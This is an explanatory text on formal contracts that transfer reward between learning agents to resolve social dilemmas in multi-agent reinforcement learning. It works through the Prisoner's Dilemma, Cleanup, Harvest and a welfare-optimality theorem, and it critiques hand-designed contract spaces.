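# Expressive and learnable contracts in multi-agent reinforcement learning

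## Social dilemmas and formal contracts between learning agents

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent observes its situation, picks an action and receives a number called a reward. Over many attempts, it learns to favour actions that bring more reward. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn at the same time in one environment. If each agent receives its own reward, nothing in the set-up makes them help one another, and what each learns to do for itself can leave all of them worse off. Christoffersen's 2024 MIT thesis, *Mitigating Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Formal Contracting*, gives the everyday example of self-driving cars in a traffic jam.

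One remedy is formal contracting. Before the agents act, one of them proposes a binding rule that moves reward between them when specified events occur, and the rule takes effect if every agent accepts it. Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022) adapted this idea from economics to learning agents in *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL*. How well it works depends heavily on which contracts the agents may propose. The contracts must be detailed enough that at least one makes good joint behaviour worthwhile for the agents. The agents must also be able to find that contract within a reasonable amount of training, which gets harder as the contracts get more detailed.

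### Markov games and welfare

The usual model of agents in a shared world is the Markov game. It has N agents and a set of states. At each step the agents see the state s, or some part of it, and all choose actions at once; their choices together form a joint action a. Agent i then collects a reward rᵢ(s, a), and the game moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on s and a. Each agent follows a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, and it adjusts that policy to raise its own expected total reward:

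Vᵢ = E[ rᵢ(s₀, a₀) + γ rᵢ(s₁, a₁) + γ² rᵢ(s₂, a₂) + … ]

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Since rᵢ depends on the joint action, one agent's choice can help or hurt another immediately. The choice can also affect the other agent's rewards much later by changing the state.

Welfare is the sum V₁ + V₂ + … + V_N of the agents' expected returns. An outcome in which one agent takes everything therefore has the same welfare as an equal split of the same amount. A social dilemma is a game in which agents who each make the best choice for themselves end up with lower welfare than they could achieve together.

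### Cleanup

Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, built a game called Cleanup that researchers on contracts later adopted. Five agents move around a two-dimensional grid that has an apple field in one place and a river in another. An apple is worth a reward of 1 to whoever eats it. Waste collects in the river: a new piece appears with probability 0.5 at each time step, until waste covers 40% of the water. The more waste there is, the more slowly apples grow back, and at saturation none grow at all. (The growth formula in the paper's supplement, taken literally, has apples growing faster in dirtier water. The main text has it the other way round, and only that way is there a dilemma.)

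Every episode starts with the river saturated with waste, so no apples grow until some agent leaves the field and clears some of it with a cleaning beam. Cleaning earns no reward, and the apples it produces appear later in the field and go to whoever is there. An agent therefore does best by staying among the apples while others clean, but if every agent does that, there are no apples to eat.

Hughes and colleagues trained selfish agents with a standard algorithm, A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic), and the agents did not find socially beneficial behaviour. When the researchers added an internal penalty for earning more than the others, two agents in each group of five learned to clean large amounts of waste, and the collective return was high. But the penalty changes the agents' own objectives, and Hughes and colleagues concede that agents with it are "quite exploitable". In Cleanup,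 it worked only when a large proportion of the group had it.

Training every agent on the group's total reward makes it hard for each agent to tell what its own actions contributed. An agent may also learn to do very little, because it receives reward for its neighbours' work. This approach also requires someone with the authority to change every agent's reward, and such an authority may not exist if the agents belong to different owners.

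Hughes and colleagues also define a social dilemma in a way that can be checked against data. Suppose k of the N agents cooperate, and let C(k) be the average payoff of the cooperators and D(k) that of the defectors. The game is a social dilemma if it meets three conditions. Agents do better when all cooperate than when all defect, so C(N) > D(0). Cooperators do better when all cooperate than when defectors exploit them. Finally, agents have some temptation to defect, which may be fear, meaning that D exceeds C when few others cooperate, or greed, meaning that D exceeds C when many do. To test Cleanup, the researchers removed the cleaning beam from some agents, which forced them to free-ride, and gave the rest a small group reward to encourage them to cooperate. They then compared the returns of cooperators and defectors for each mix of the two and found that Cleanup met the definition.

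### What a contract is

In the scheme of Christoffersen and colleagues, a contract θ assigns to every state s and joint action a a list of transfers, one for each agent. The transfer θᵢ(s, a) is positive if agent i receives reward and negative if it pays. With the contract in force, agent i collects

rᵢ(s, a) + θᵢ(s, a), where θ₁(s, a) + … + θ_N(s, a) = 0.

The transfers are zero-sum, so for any fixed behaviour, welfare is the same with or without the contract. If welfare rises after signing, the agents must have changed what they do. Cleanup's built-in punishment, by contrast, destroys reward. An agent can fire a fining beam that subtracts 1 from its own reward and 50 from the target's, and no agent receives those 51 units. In Harvest, a companion game about overpicking, Hughes and colleagues found that agents sustained cooperation with such fines but lost huge amounts of collective reward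 to them.

A contract also includes a payment on signing, again zero-sum, made once before play begins. This payment helps when a contract raises the total reward but leaves one agent worse off. Suppose agent A expects 10 without a contract and B expects 2, while under some contract A would get 7 and B would get 9. The total rises from 12 to 16, but A would refuse. If B pays A 4 on signing, A ends with 11 and B with 5, so both have a reason to agree.

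Formal contracting assumes that agents can transfer reward to one another one for one, as with money, and that some mechanism enforces the transfers. Christoffersen's thesis describes this mechanism as software infrastructure through which agents commit in advance.

### Proposal, acceptance, play

The contract enters the Markov game through two extra moves at the front.

1. One agent, the proposer, picks a contract θ from the contract space Θ, which is the set of contracts that may be proposed.
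2. Every other agent accepts or rejects it.
3. The original game begins. If all accepted, the agents play with the altered rewards rᵢ + θᵢ until the end, and none can withdraw. If even one refused, they play with their original rewards.

The augmented game is also a Markov game, with the contract in force as part of the state. Each agent can therefore make its behaviour depend on the contract, and a designer can run an ordinary learning algorithm on the game.

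### A fine in the Prisoner's Dilemma

The smallest example has one state and one round. Two agents, A and B, each choose to cooperate or defect, and each cell below gives A's payoff followed by B's.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| A defects | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

If B cooperates, A gets 0 by defecting and −1 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets −2 by defecting and −3 by cooperating. Defecting is better for A in both cases, so it is A's dominant action. The same is true for B, so both defect and get −2 each, although they would get −1 each if both cooperated.

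Suppose they have signed a contract under which an agent that defects pays 1.5 to the other. A lone defector's payoff drops from 0 to −1.5, and the exploited agent's payoff rises from −3 to −1.5. If both defect, the payments cancel out.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | −1, −1 | −1.5, −1.5 |
| A defects | −1.5, −1.5 | −2, −2 |

Cooperation is now the dominant action. If the other agent cooperates, cooperating yields −1 and defecting yields −1.5. If the other agent defects, cooperating yields −1.5 and defecting yields −2.

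Any fine f above 1 makes cooperation dominant, so 1.5 is only one of many values that would work. An agent facing a cooperator gets −1 for cooperating and −f for defecting. An agent facing a defector gets −3 + f for cooperating and −2 for defecting. In both cases, cooperating is better if f > 1. In the terms of Hughes and colleagues, greed and fear are both exactly 1 in this game, so one fine can cancel both. A fine of 0.5 would leave defection dominant, while a fine of 10 would work as well as 1.5 because two agents who both cooperate never pay it.

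Both agents sign the contract because each expects a payoff of −1 with it and −2 without it. Accepting a fine on oneself is worthwhile here because the same fine binds the other agent.

### Subgame-perfect equilibrium

That last argument works backwards from the end of the game and relies on a stronger notion of equilibrium than Nash equilibrium. In a Nash equilibrium, no agent can gain by changing its strategy alone, but this condition is too weak to guarantee that contracts resolve the dilemma. For example, suppose B rejects every contract and then defects, while A proposes a useless fine of zero and also defects. A can't gain by offering a better contract because B would reject it, and B can't gain by being willing to accept contracts because A offers only the useless one. These strategies therefore form a Nash equilibrium of the augmented game in which both agents still defect.

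A subgame-perfect equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own strategy, starting from any state, including states that play never reaches. The stubborn strategy fails this test because, if A offers a fine of 1.5, B gets −2 by rejecting it and −1 by accepting it, so B does better to accept. Knowing this, A does better to offer it.

One can solve the whole game this way, starting from the last stage. Play after signing yields −1 each, and play after refusal yields −2 each, so B accepts any offer that leaves it with more than −2. If signing payments are allowed, A can ask B for a payment of almost 1 along with the fine, and B should still accept. A then ends up close to 0 and B close to −2. The total rises from −4 to −2, the best this game permits, but A gets nearly all of the gain, so the scheme improves welfare without guaranteeing fairness.

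Christoffersen and colleagues prove that, when the state is fully observable and the contract space is rich enough, every subgame-perfect equilibrium reaches the highest possible welfare. The proof does not establish that agents learning by trial and error will reach such an equilibrium, and the paper offers a training method, MOCA, to help them do so.

### Gifts and promised actions

Agents can also transfer reward without a contract. *Gifting in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lupu and Precup, 2020) studies a mechanism in which giving reward to another agent is an additional, voluntary action available during play. This does not help in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. A gift reduces the giver's reward by the same amount whatever the other agent does at that moment, so an agent always does better to keep it, and defecting without giving remains dominant. A promise to pay for cooperation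 is useful only if the agent making it cannot back out afterwards.

Wang, Beliaev and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting*, prove more generally that adding zero-sum gifts to a one-shot game does not change its pure-strategy Nash equilibria (those in which no agent randomises), and that no gifts are given in these equilibria. Gifts can still affect which equilibrium agents learn. In the Stag Hunt, two agents get 2 each if both hunt, an agent that forages gets 1 for certain, and an agent that hunts alone gets −2, −6 or −10 depending on the version. Both agents hunting is already an equilibrium, but hunting is risky, so learners often settle on foraging. Gifts early in training reduce that risk, and more pairs end up hunting. Gifting can therefore steer learners towards a good equilibrium that the game already has, whereas a contract can create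 one in a game that has none, such as the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma.

The contrast is less clear in longer games. Wang and colleagues point out that when agents play repeatedly, gifting may introduce new equilibria in which one agent's behaviour depends on receiving a gift. Christoffersen and colleagues argue against gifting more broadly than the one-shot proof supports, since Markov games have many steps and look more like the repeated case.

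Another approach has agents commit to particular actions. In *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2020), agents learn to sign contracts with a potential ally, at first binding ones and later ones that they enforce through punishment. The games are zero-sum, so an alliance can gain only at the expense of a player outside it, and total welfare stays constant. Committing to an action is easy in a game with one move, but in Cleanup an agent that wanted to commit itself fully would have to specify what it will do for every arrangement of waste, apples and neighbours. A contract that pays the agent for clearing waste lets it learn how and when to do so.

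### Flexible enough, simple enough

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a contract can be a single number, the size of the fine. Any fine above 1 works, so an agent choosing at random would quickly find a good contract. Cleanup is harder because the contract has to specify which events trigger a payment, who pays, and whether the amount changes as the river gets cleaner. The most general contract would set a separate transfer for every joint action in every state. Hughes and colleagues gave each of their five agents between eight and ten actions. Even with eight, there are 8⁵ = 32,768 joint actions, and each needs four numbers, since the five transfers must sum to zero. That makes 131,072 numbers for a single state, too many for any agent to find good values by trial and error.

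*Formal contracts mitigate social dilemmas in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Haupt, Christoffersen and colleagues, 2024), the later journal version of the work, shows that richer contract spaces lead to higher welfare, even when agents see only part of the state. On this account, the reason to keep the space small is the effort of exploring it, not incentives. Haupt and colleagues therefore treat the design of a contract space as a trade-off between exploration and exploitation, that is, between the effort of trying out contracts and the reward from using good ones.

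In the original paper, Christoffersen and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that they engineered their contracts by hand. To scale the method to larger problems, designers would need contracts flexible enough to bring about good behaviour yet simple enough for agents to learn, but they lacked general techniques for choosing them.

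## How rich a set of contracts must be to guarantee the best joint outcome

Theorem 3.1 of *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* shows that every subgame-perfect equilibrium reaches the highest possible welfare in Markov games where every agent sees the full state. This guarantee holds if the contract space Θ contains every rule that assigns zero-sum transfers, up to some maximum size, to each combination of a state and a joint action.

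An invented game with two farms on a stream illustrates the proof. The upstream farm, U, decides once, at the start, whether to keep the water or release it. If U keeps it, U earns 0.9 per step and the downstream farm, D, loses 1. If U releases it, U loses 1 per step and D earns 1. With a discount factor of 0.99, a constant reward of 1 per step is worth 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 in total.

| | U's return | D's return | Welfare |
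|---|---|---|---|
| U keeps the water | 90 | −100 | −10 |
| U releases the water | −100 | 100 | 0 |

Without a contract U keeps the water, and welfare is 10 lower than it could be.

### The most a proposer can gain

The proof starts by working out the best result the proposer could hope for. If any agent refuses the offer, all of them play the original game. Let wᵢ be what agent i expects to get there. An agent can always secure wᵢ by refusing, so it won't accept a contract that leaves it with less. Transfers only move reward around, so no contract can lift the total above W*, the highest welfare possible. The proposer can therefore get at most

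W* − (the sum of wᵢ over all the other agents).

Suppose D is the proposer. U gets 90 if it refuses, and W* is 0, so D can get at most 0 − 90 = −90, which is 10 better than the −100 it gets without a contract. The rest of the proof shows that D can get arbitrarily close to −90.

### A contract that dictates the plan

To reach the cap, the proposer needs a contract that makes the agents follow a joint policy that achieves the maximum welfare, W*. In a fully observed game with finitely many states and actions, at least one such policy, π*, is deterministic, meaning it specifies one action for each agent in each state. The proof uses a forcing contract, which takes reward from any agent that deviates from π* and gives it to the other agents. No reward is transferred while every agent follows π*.

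If the fine is larger than anything an agent could gain by departing from the plan, following the plan is an equilibrium. But the theorem covers every equilibrium, so the proof must also rule out bad ones in which several agents depart together. One way is to make the fines so large that an agent following the plan receives enough to cover any damage when another agent departs. Each agent can then secure its planned return by following the plan, whatever the others do, so it gets at least that much in any equilibrium. The planned returns add up to W*, the largest total any behaviour can yield, so every equilibrium after signing has welfare of exactly W*.

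### Signing payments and refusals

U would never sign the forcing contract without a payment, since releasing the water gives it −100 and refusing gives it 90. D therefore pays U 190 up front for signing, which leaves U with 90 and D with 100 − 190 = −90, the cap. In general, the proposer pays agent i the amount wᵢ minus what i will get under the plan. If the plan gives i more than wᵢ, this amount is negative and i pays the proposer.

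At 190, U is indifferent between signing and refusing. Refusing every offer in the hope of a higher price fails for the same reason as B's stubborn strategy in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If D offers 190.01, U gets 90.01 by accepting and 90 by refusing. D can always offer slightly more than 190, so in equilibrium it gets at least −90. U gets at least 90, so together they get at least 0, which is W*, and the theorem follows.

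If the agents already play optimally without a contract, the cap equals what the proposer gets anyway, and the others can refuse every contract without doing harm.

The argument assumes that what follows a refusal doesn't depend on which offer the agents refused. This holds if policies depend only on the current state, since every refusal leads to the same state. But if the original game has several equilibria and agents can remember the rejected offer, they could punish a proposer for offering an efficient contract by switching to an equilibrium that is worse for the proposer.

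With three or more agents, the order in which they answer an offer also matters. Suppose two agents answer simultaneously and both would gain from accepting. If one refuses, the other's answer changes nothing, so both refusing is a subgame-perfect equilibrium. Answering in turn rules this out, because the last agent will accept if the others have, and the earlier agents can count on that. With simultaneous answers, the guarantee needs an extra assumption, for example that each agent answers as if its answer were decisive.

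### How large the fine must be

The proof in *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* sets the fine at Rmax/(1 − γ), where Rmax is the largest reward an agent can get in one step and γ is the discount factor. With Rmax = 1 and the paper's appendix value of γ = 0.99, the fine is 100. That is the most an agent could earn over the whole game, so the fine seems large enough to deter any departure from the plan.

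This is right if rewards are never negative, but the paper allows rewards anywhere between −Rmax and Rmax. An agent may then get as little as −100 by following the plan and as much as 100, before paying the fine, by departing from it. The gain from departing can therefore approach 200.

In the stream game, a fine of 100 fails. If U releases the water as the contract requires, it gets −100. If it keeps the water and pays the fine, it gets 90 − 100 = −10. U therefore breaks the contract, and welfare stays at −10, the same as without a contract. Doubling the fine to 2Rmax/(1 − γ) = 200 fixes the proof. U would then get −110 by keeping the water, so it releases the water instead.

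The theorem still holds if the bound on transfers is large enough. The bound must also allow for signing payments, since the 190 that D pays U is more than 100 too. For the argument that covers every equilibrium, a safe choice is to make an agent that departs from the plan pay 200 to each other agent, which comes to 800 in a group of five.

Fines of this size are hard on agents that are still learning. If an agent follows the plan but tries something else in 1% of its steps, a fine of 200 each time averages 2 per step, twice the largest reward it can earn.

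Contracts with much smaller payments can work in particular games. In the stream game, D could pay U 1.95 at every step in which the water has been released. U would then get −1 + 1.95 = 0.95 per step instead of 0.9, and D would get 1 − 1.95 = −0.95 instead of −1. Each would gain 5 over the whole game, with no fine and no signing payment. Any rate between 1.9 and 2 would also work. The forcing contract needs large sums because the proof has to cover every game within the reward limits, including the worst.

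### The plan inside the contract

To write a forcing contract, the proposer has to know π*, the best action for every agent in every state. Finding π* requires solving the planning problem for the whole group at once. A group that could solve it would need contracts only to make every agent follow the plan. The theorem shows that incentives need not prevent the best outcome, but whoever chooses the contract still has to solve the planning problem.

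A forcing contract is shorter than a general one, but finding the right one is still a large problem. It needs only one joint action per state, plus the fine. In a game with 100 states and two agents with five actions each, there are 25 joint actions. A general contract sets a transfer for each of the 2,500 combinations of state and joint action, while a forcing contract specifies 100 joint actions. But there are 25¹⁰⁰ ways to choose them, or about 6 × 10¹³⁹. That is too many to try one by one, so the proposer has to work out π* by planning or learn it from experience.

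The proof also shows that the contract space can be much smaller than the theorem suggests. Because the proof uses only a single forcing contract and a signing payment of any size, a space with only those would give the same guarantee. With two agents, the payment would be the only adjustable number. A designer needs the full space only if they don't know the best plan and so can't tell which forcing contract to include. In experiments, designers can use much smaller spaces because of what they know about the game.

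The proposer also needs to know what the others would get without a contract. Suppose U expects 90 from refusing, but D believes the figure is 80. D offers 180, which would leave U with 80, so U refuses. Welfare stays at −10 even though both could have gained. This mistake can't arise in the theorem, because equilibrium strategies account for every agent's refusal payoff, but real learners have to estimate those payoffs.

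Economists who study such contracts often state their enforcement assumptions explicitly. *Contractual Chains* models players who sign contracts in pairs. It assumes that everyone can verify all productive actions, that an outside party enforces the transfers, and that payoffs are linear in money. Theorem 3.1 needs the enforcement and one-for-one transfers that all formal contracts rely on. It also needs verifiable actions, because a forcing contract can only fine departures that can be detected.

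Agents must also be able to pay any fine they incur. The fine of 200 is more than U could earn in the entire game. If the fine could take no more than the 90 that U earns by keeping the water, U would end up with 0 by breaking the contract and −100 by honouring it. No fine written into the contract would then deter U. In a simulation, rewards can be as negative as needed, but a firm or person with limited funds may be unable to pay such a fine.

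### Contracts that depend only on states

To make the space smaller, *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* considers games with detectable deviations, in which the next state reveals any departure from the plan. If an agent was supposed to clear waste and the waste is still there a step later, a contract can fine the agent without a record of its action. Transfers can then depend on the current state and the next state instead of the current state and the joint action. With |S| states, there are |S|² such state pairs, and the paper presents this as a reduction in the dimension of the contract space.

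The space with |S|² entries is smaller than the general space, which has |S| × |A| entries, only if there are more joint actions than states. Here |S| is the number of states and |A| is the number of joint actions, found by multiplying together the number of actions available to each agent. With N agents, each entry in either space holds N − 1 free numbers.

| States | Joint actions | Entries by state and joint action | Entries by state and next state |
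|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25 | 2,500 | 10,000 |
| 25 | 25 | 625 | 625 |
| 10 | 25 | 250 | 100 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 |

With 100 states and 25 joint actions, a contract that depends on the current and next states has 10,000 entries. This is four times the 2,500 entries of a contract in Theorem 3.1, which depends on the current state and joint action. The paper gives the reduction as a factor of |A₁| × … × |Aₙ|, which would be 25 here. That would be correct if the original contract also depended on the next state, since it would then have 250,000 entries. Relative to the contracts in Theorem 3.1, the factor is |A|/|S|, or one quarter.

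In games like Cleanup, states easily outnumber joint actions. Sixteen patches of river that can each be clean or dirty have 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible patterns, twice the 32,768 joint actions of five agents, before counting apples or the agents' positions. Adding agents increases both numbers, so it would not necessarily reverse the comparison. Each added agent with eight actions multiplies the number of joint actions by eight, giving ten agents over a billion, but its position also multiplies the number of states. Christoffersen leaves larger problems with more agents to future work.

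Contracts that depend only on states can also be smaller in games where the state doesn't reveal enough for them to work. The Prisoner's Dilemma, in the bottom row of the table, has one state and four joint actions, so such a contract has one entry instead of four. But the state is the same whatever the agents do, so it doesn't show who defected, and no contract of this kind can fine defection.

In general, if each joint action had to lead to a different next state, the game would have at least as many states as joint actions, and |S|² could never be the smaller number. A saving is possible only if different joint actions can lead to the same next state, which makes it harder to tell what the agents did.

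A forcing contract can tolerate some of this blurring because it depends only on which agents departed from the plan, not on which wrong actions they took. With two agents, the next state must distinguish four cases: neither departed, only A did, only B did, or both did. In a game with 100 states and exactly four possible successors for each, a contract would need entries for only 400 pairs of states. That is fewer than the 2,500 entries of the general space, even though this game has more states than joint actions. A fairer count therefore leaves out transitions that can't happen. If transitions are deterministic, this count never exceeds |S| × |A|, because each joint action leads from a given state to a single next state.

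The next state must show who departed from the plan, not just that someone did. Suppose A and B could each gain 1 by departing, and the contract can tell only that one of them did. To deter both, it must take more than 1 from each of them after any departure. Zero-sum transfers between two agents can't do this, since whatever one pays, the other receives. If A pays the fine, B has a reason to depart in order to collect it. An outside party could take the money from both, but the scheme doesn't have one.

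### Richer spaces when agents see only part of the state

Theorem 3.1 requires full observability, which many games of interest lack. For those games, Haupt and colleagues have the weaker result that richer contract spaces lead to higher welfare. They conclude that a designer has no incentive-based reason to keep the contract space small.

The signing payment suggests why richer contract spaces should help. Suppose the agents sign a contract θ and then settle into the behaviour it leads to, with welfare W(θ). The proposer can use signing payments to leave each of the other agents with just its refusal payoff and keep the rest, which is W(θ) minus the sum of those payoffs. Since the refusal payoffs are the same for every θ, the proposer does best by choosing the contract with the highest welfare. If the designer adds contracts to the space, the old ones remain available and the proposer will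 switch only to one with higher welfare, so welfare either stays the same or improves.

Without signing payments, a richer space can make things worse. Suppose A proposes and B responds, with these returns.

| Contract | A's return | B's return | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| θ₁ | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| θ₂ | 4 | 1.5 | 5.5 |

If only θ₁ is available, A proposes it and welfare is 6. If the designer adds θ₂, A proposes that instead, because it gets 4 rather than 3. B accepts because 1.5 is better than the 1 it would get by refusing, and welfare falls to 5.5. With signing payments, A proposes θ₁ even when θ₂ is available, because it can ask B for almost 2 and end up with nearly 5, whereas θ₂ would bring it at most 4.5. A designer who leaves out signing payments to keep the space simple therefore has to consider whether adding a contract would lead the proposer to choose one with lower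 welfare.

The argument needs two further conditions. First, the agents must respond to an old contract in the same way after the designer adds new ones. If a contract has several equilibria and the agents move from a good one to a bad one, welfare can fall even though every old contract is still available. Second, the proposer must not have relevant private information. If it does, the others can infer something from its offer, and they may turn down a contract they would have accepted from an uninformed proposer. Agents that sign before anyone has observed anything avoid this second problem.

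A contract can raise welfare without achieving the highest possible welfare. Suppose that an agent in Cleanup can't see the river from the apple field, but the software enforcing the contract can. A forcing contract could require the agent to clean whenever the waste passes some level, but the agent wouldn't know when that happens, so it would be fined for breaking a rule it has no way to follow. The fair benchmark in such a game is the best joint policy that the agents can carry out with what they see, which may have much lower welfare than a planner with a full view could achieve. If the enforcing software can't see the relevant events either, even that benchmark may be out of reach, because the contract can't attach fines or rewards to events the software doesn't detect.

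The conclusion of Haupt and colleagues applies to equilibrium, where the proposer knows what each contract will lead to. A proposer that is still learning has only estimates. In a large contract space, some bad contracts will look good by chance, and the proposer may choose one of them. This gives the designer a reason to leave out some contracts, even if none would do harm in equilibrium. How strong that reason is depends on how the agents explore the space.

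### Who keeps the gain, and who may propose

The lopsided split of the gain in the Prisoner's Dilemma follows a general rule. Under Theorem 3.1, the proposer takes the whole surplus, which is the difference between the highest welfare and the welfare without a contract. In the stream game, a contract raises welfare from −10 to 0, so the surplus is 10. When D proposes, D moves from −100 to −90 and U stays at 90. When U proposes, it can demand a payment of 200 from D, which raises U from 90 to 100 and leaves D at −100.

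This also means a contract does not help an agent with a poor starting position unless that agent is the proposer. Without a contract, U takes the water and D loses 100, and the scheme treats this outcome as the baseline that U can fall back on. D therefore has to pay U to get the water.

Choosing the proposer by a fair coin flip would split the gain equally but leave the unequal baseline unchanged. U would expect 95 and D would expect −95, the same as with the steady payment of 1.95 per step. Each game would still have only one proposer, so the proof still holds.

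*Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* gives a counterexample (Example A.2 in its appendix) showing that the result can fail when several agents propose contracts. The demand game from bargaining theory illustrates one way competing proposals can fail. In the Prisoner's Dilemma of the previous section, a contract raises the total from −4 to −2, a surplus of 2. Suppose each agent announces how much of the surplus it wants, and the contract takes effect only if the claims add up to 2 or less. If both claim 2, there is no contract and both defect. Either agent could make the contract take effect only by lowering its own claim to 0, and it would then gain nothing. Neither agent can do better by changing its claim alone, so the failure to agree is an equilibrium.

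With two proposers, each cares about its own share as well as the total, and may risk a smaller total to get a larger share. The proof avoids this by giving one agent all the bargaining power. That agent keeps everything beyond what the others would get by refusing, so it wants the total to be as large as possible.

A single proposer making one offer to everyone is easy to arrange in a simulation but harder to arrange among independent parties. In *Contractual Chains*, each pair contracts privately, and a contract can't impose payments on anyone outside the pair. Theorem 3.1 gives no guarantee for such a network, because it relies on a forcing contract that binds the whole group and is void if any agent refuses.

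## What designers built into contracts by hand

The contracts in Theorem 3.1 can set a separate transfer for every state and joint action. In the experiments of *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL*, however, agents could choose only one number in the contracts they proposed and signed. The researchers fixed everything else by hand before training, for each of five games. In the table, n is the number of agents and θ is the number they choose.

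| Game | What triggers a payment | Who pays | Who receives | Range of θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | An agent defects | The defector | The other agents | 0 to n |
| Public Goods | An agent holds back money it could invest | That agent | The other agents | 0 to 1.2 per unit held back |
| Harvest | An agent eats an apple with fewer than 4 other apples within a radius of 5 | The eater | The other agents | 0 to 10 per apple |
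| Cleanup | An agent removes a piece of waste | The other agents | The cleaner | 0 to 0.2 per piece |
| Emergency Merge | An ambulance crosses a merge with cars behind it | The ambulance | Each car behind it | 0 to 100 per unit of distance |

The researchers' code repository, Algorithmic Alignment Lab's *Formal Contracts for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, divides the work the same way. It lists one ready-made contract class each for Harvest, Cleanup and the driving game, and anyone who runs an experiment with contracts has to name the contract space in a configuration file. Training can change θ but not the trigger or who pays.

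### Fines in the two one-shot games

In the two-agent Prisoner's Dilemma worked through earlier, any fine above 1 makes cooperation dominant. Fines for two agents can range from 0 to 2, so half of that range works. If the gain from defecting stayed at 1 as the group grew, 75% of the range from 0 to n would work for four agents and 88% for eight.

Public Goods goes the other way. Each agent has one unit of money and invests some part of it, xᵢ. The game multiplies the total investment by 1.2 and splits the result equally, so agent i gets

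rᵢ = (1.2/n)(x₁ + … + xₙ) − xᵢ.

Each unit invested raises welfare by 0.2, but the investor gets back only 0.6 units when there are two agents and 0.15 when there are eight. A selfish agent therefore invests nothing.

Under the contract, agent i also pays θ(1 − xᵢ) to the others. It may receive fines from them too, but those don't depend on what it invests. Investing one more unit therefore changes its reward by

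1.2/n − 1 + θ,

which is positive once θ exceeds 1 − 1.2/n. Above that value every agent does best to invest everything, and below it every agent does best to invest nothing.

| Agents | θ must exceed | Useful share of the range 0 to 1.2 | Average random draws to find a useful θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.40 | 67% | 1.5 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 42% | 2.4 |
| 8 | 0.85 | 29% | 3.4 |
| Very many | 1.00 | 17% | 6 |

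The paper doesn't report these shares. They follow from the payoffs and the range if every value between 0 and 1.2 is equally likely.

Even the worst case, six random draws, is an easy search, because the designer knows that under-investment is the problem and roughly how large the fine has to be. A badly set range would make the search much harder. If the designer had capped θ at 0.8, the contract would still work for two or four agents, but no permitted value would work for eight. An experiment with small groups would not reveal this problem.

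Setting the cap very high makes each learner's reward swing widely, even though the fines cancel out across the group. With a range of 0 to 12, about 93% of the values would work for eight agents. But at the top of that range, an agent that invests half its money pays a fine of 6, while all eight agents together gain only 1.6 from investing everything.

The sharp threshold makes the search harder in another way. With eight agents, fines of 0.1 and 0.8 both lead to no investment once play has settled, so a proposer that tries both can't tell whether to raise or lower the fine.

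The rule also treats all agents and all investments alike. Suppose one agent's money produced only 0.9 for the group per unit invested, instead of 1.2. The group would be better off if that agent kept its money, but the fine would push it to invest anyway. Exempting that agent would require a contract that distinguishes between agents, which this contract space doesn't contain.

### Harvest: protecting the last apples

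Agents in Harvest walk around a field and eat apples for a reward of 1 each. Hughes and colleagues made apples regrow faster where there are more uneaten apples nearby. If agents strip a patch bare, it never grows back. An agent that spares the last few apples gives up immediate reward, and any agent that passes later can eat the apples that grow from them. The more agents harvest in one patch, the greater the risk that they destroy it.

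Uneaten apples are worth nothing to anyone, so eating is harmful only when it takes apples that a patch needs to recover. The contract therefore lets agents eat freely in dense patches and fines them only for eating an apple with fewer than four neighbours.

On an open grid, 80 squares lie within a straight-line distance of 5 from any given square. The fine applies only if at most three of them hold apples, so agents can thin out a patch heavily before they owe anything.

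Finding a suitable θ is then easy. An apple is worth 1, so any fine above 1 makes eating a protected apple an immediate loss, and nine-tenths of the range from 0 to 10 lies above 1. The 4 and the 5 were harder to choose, and the agents had no say in them. Raising θ increases the fine but doesn't change when it applies. If patches recovered best with ten apples nearby, agents could still thin them to about four without being fined, whatever θ they had agreed to.

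Researchers knew what cooperation in Harvest looked like well before anyone wrote this contract. To test whether the game was a social dilemma, Hughes and colleagues created cooperative agents by preventing them from gathering apples in low-density areas. The later contract penalises nearly the same behaviour.

A fixed cutoff can't adapt to circumstances. Suppose apples grew quickly in summer and slowly in winter. A patch with three apples might recover within a few steps in summer and need protection in winter, but the contract would impose the same fine in both seasons. The designer could add a separate cutoff for each season, but the agents would then have three numbers to choose instead of one. The right cutoff may also depend on how many agents are harvesting, because a larger group can take the last apples from a sparse patch before it recovers.

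Even in the original game, the rule is wrong on the last step of an episode. The episode ends after 1,000 steps and the field resets, so there is no future harvest to protect, and the group does best if agents eat every apple within reach. With a fine above 1, agents leave the protected apples uneaten. The loss is small, but avoiding it would require a contract that depends on the time remaining.

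*Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* found that Harvest is only a weak dilemma with two agents. A contract has little to fix there, so two-agent results are poor evidence for or against the choice of trigger.

### Cleanup: paying for waste removed

In Cleanup, the contract offers a reward instead of a fine. The designer had to know that waste in the river stops apples growing in a field some distance away. An agent or designer who had looked only at the field, where agents earn their reward, wouldn't know this.

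At the maximum rate of 0.2 per piece of waste, an agent has to remove five pieces to earn as much as it would from one apple. In a group of five, each of the other four agents pays 0.05 per piece. In the version that Hughes and colleagues built, a new piece appears on at most half of all steps, so over 1,000 steps cleaners can earn only about 100 between them, plus whatever they get for the waste there at the start. Whether that makes cleaning worthwhile depends on how many apples they miss while cleaning, and the cap of 0.2 is in effect a guess about this.

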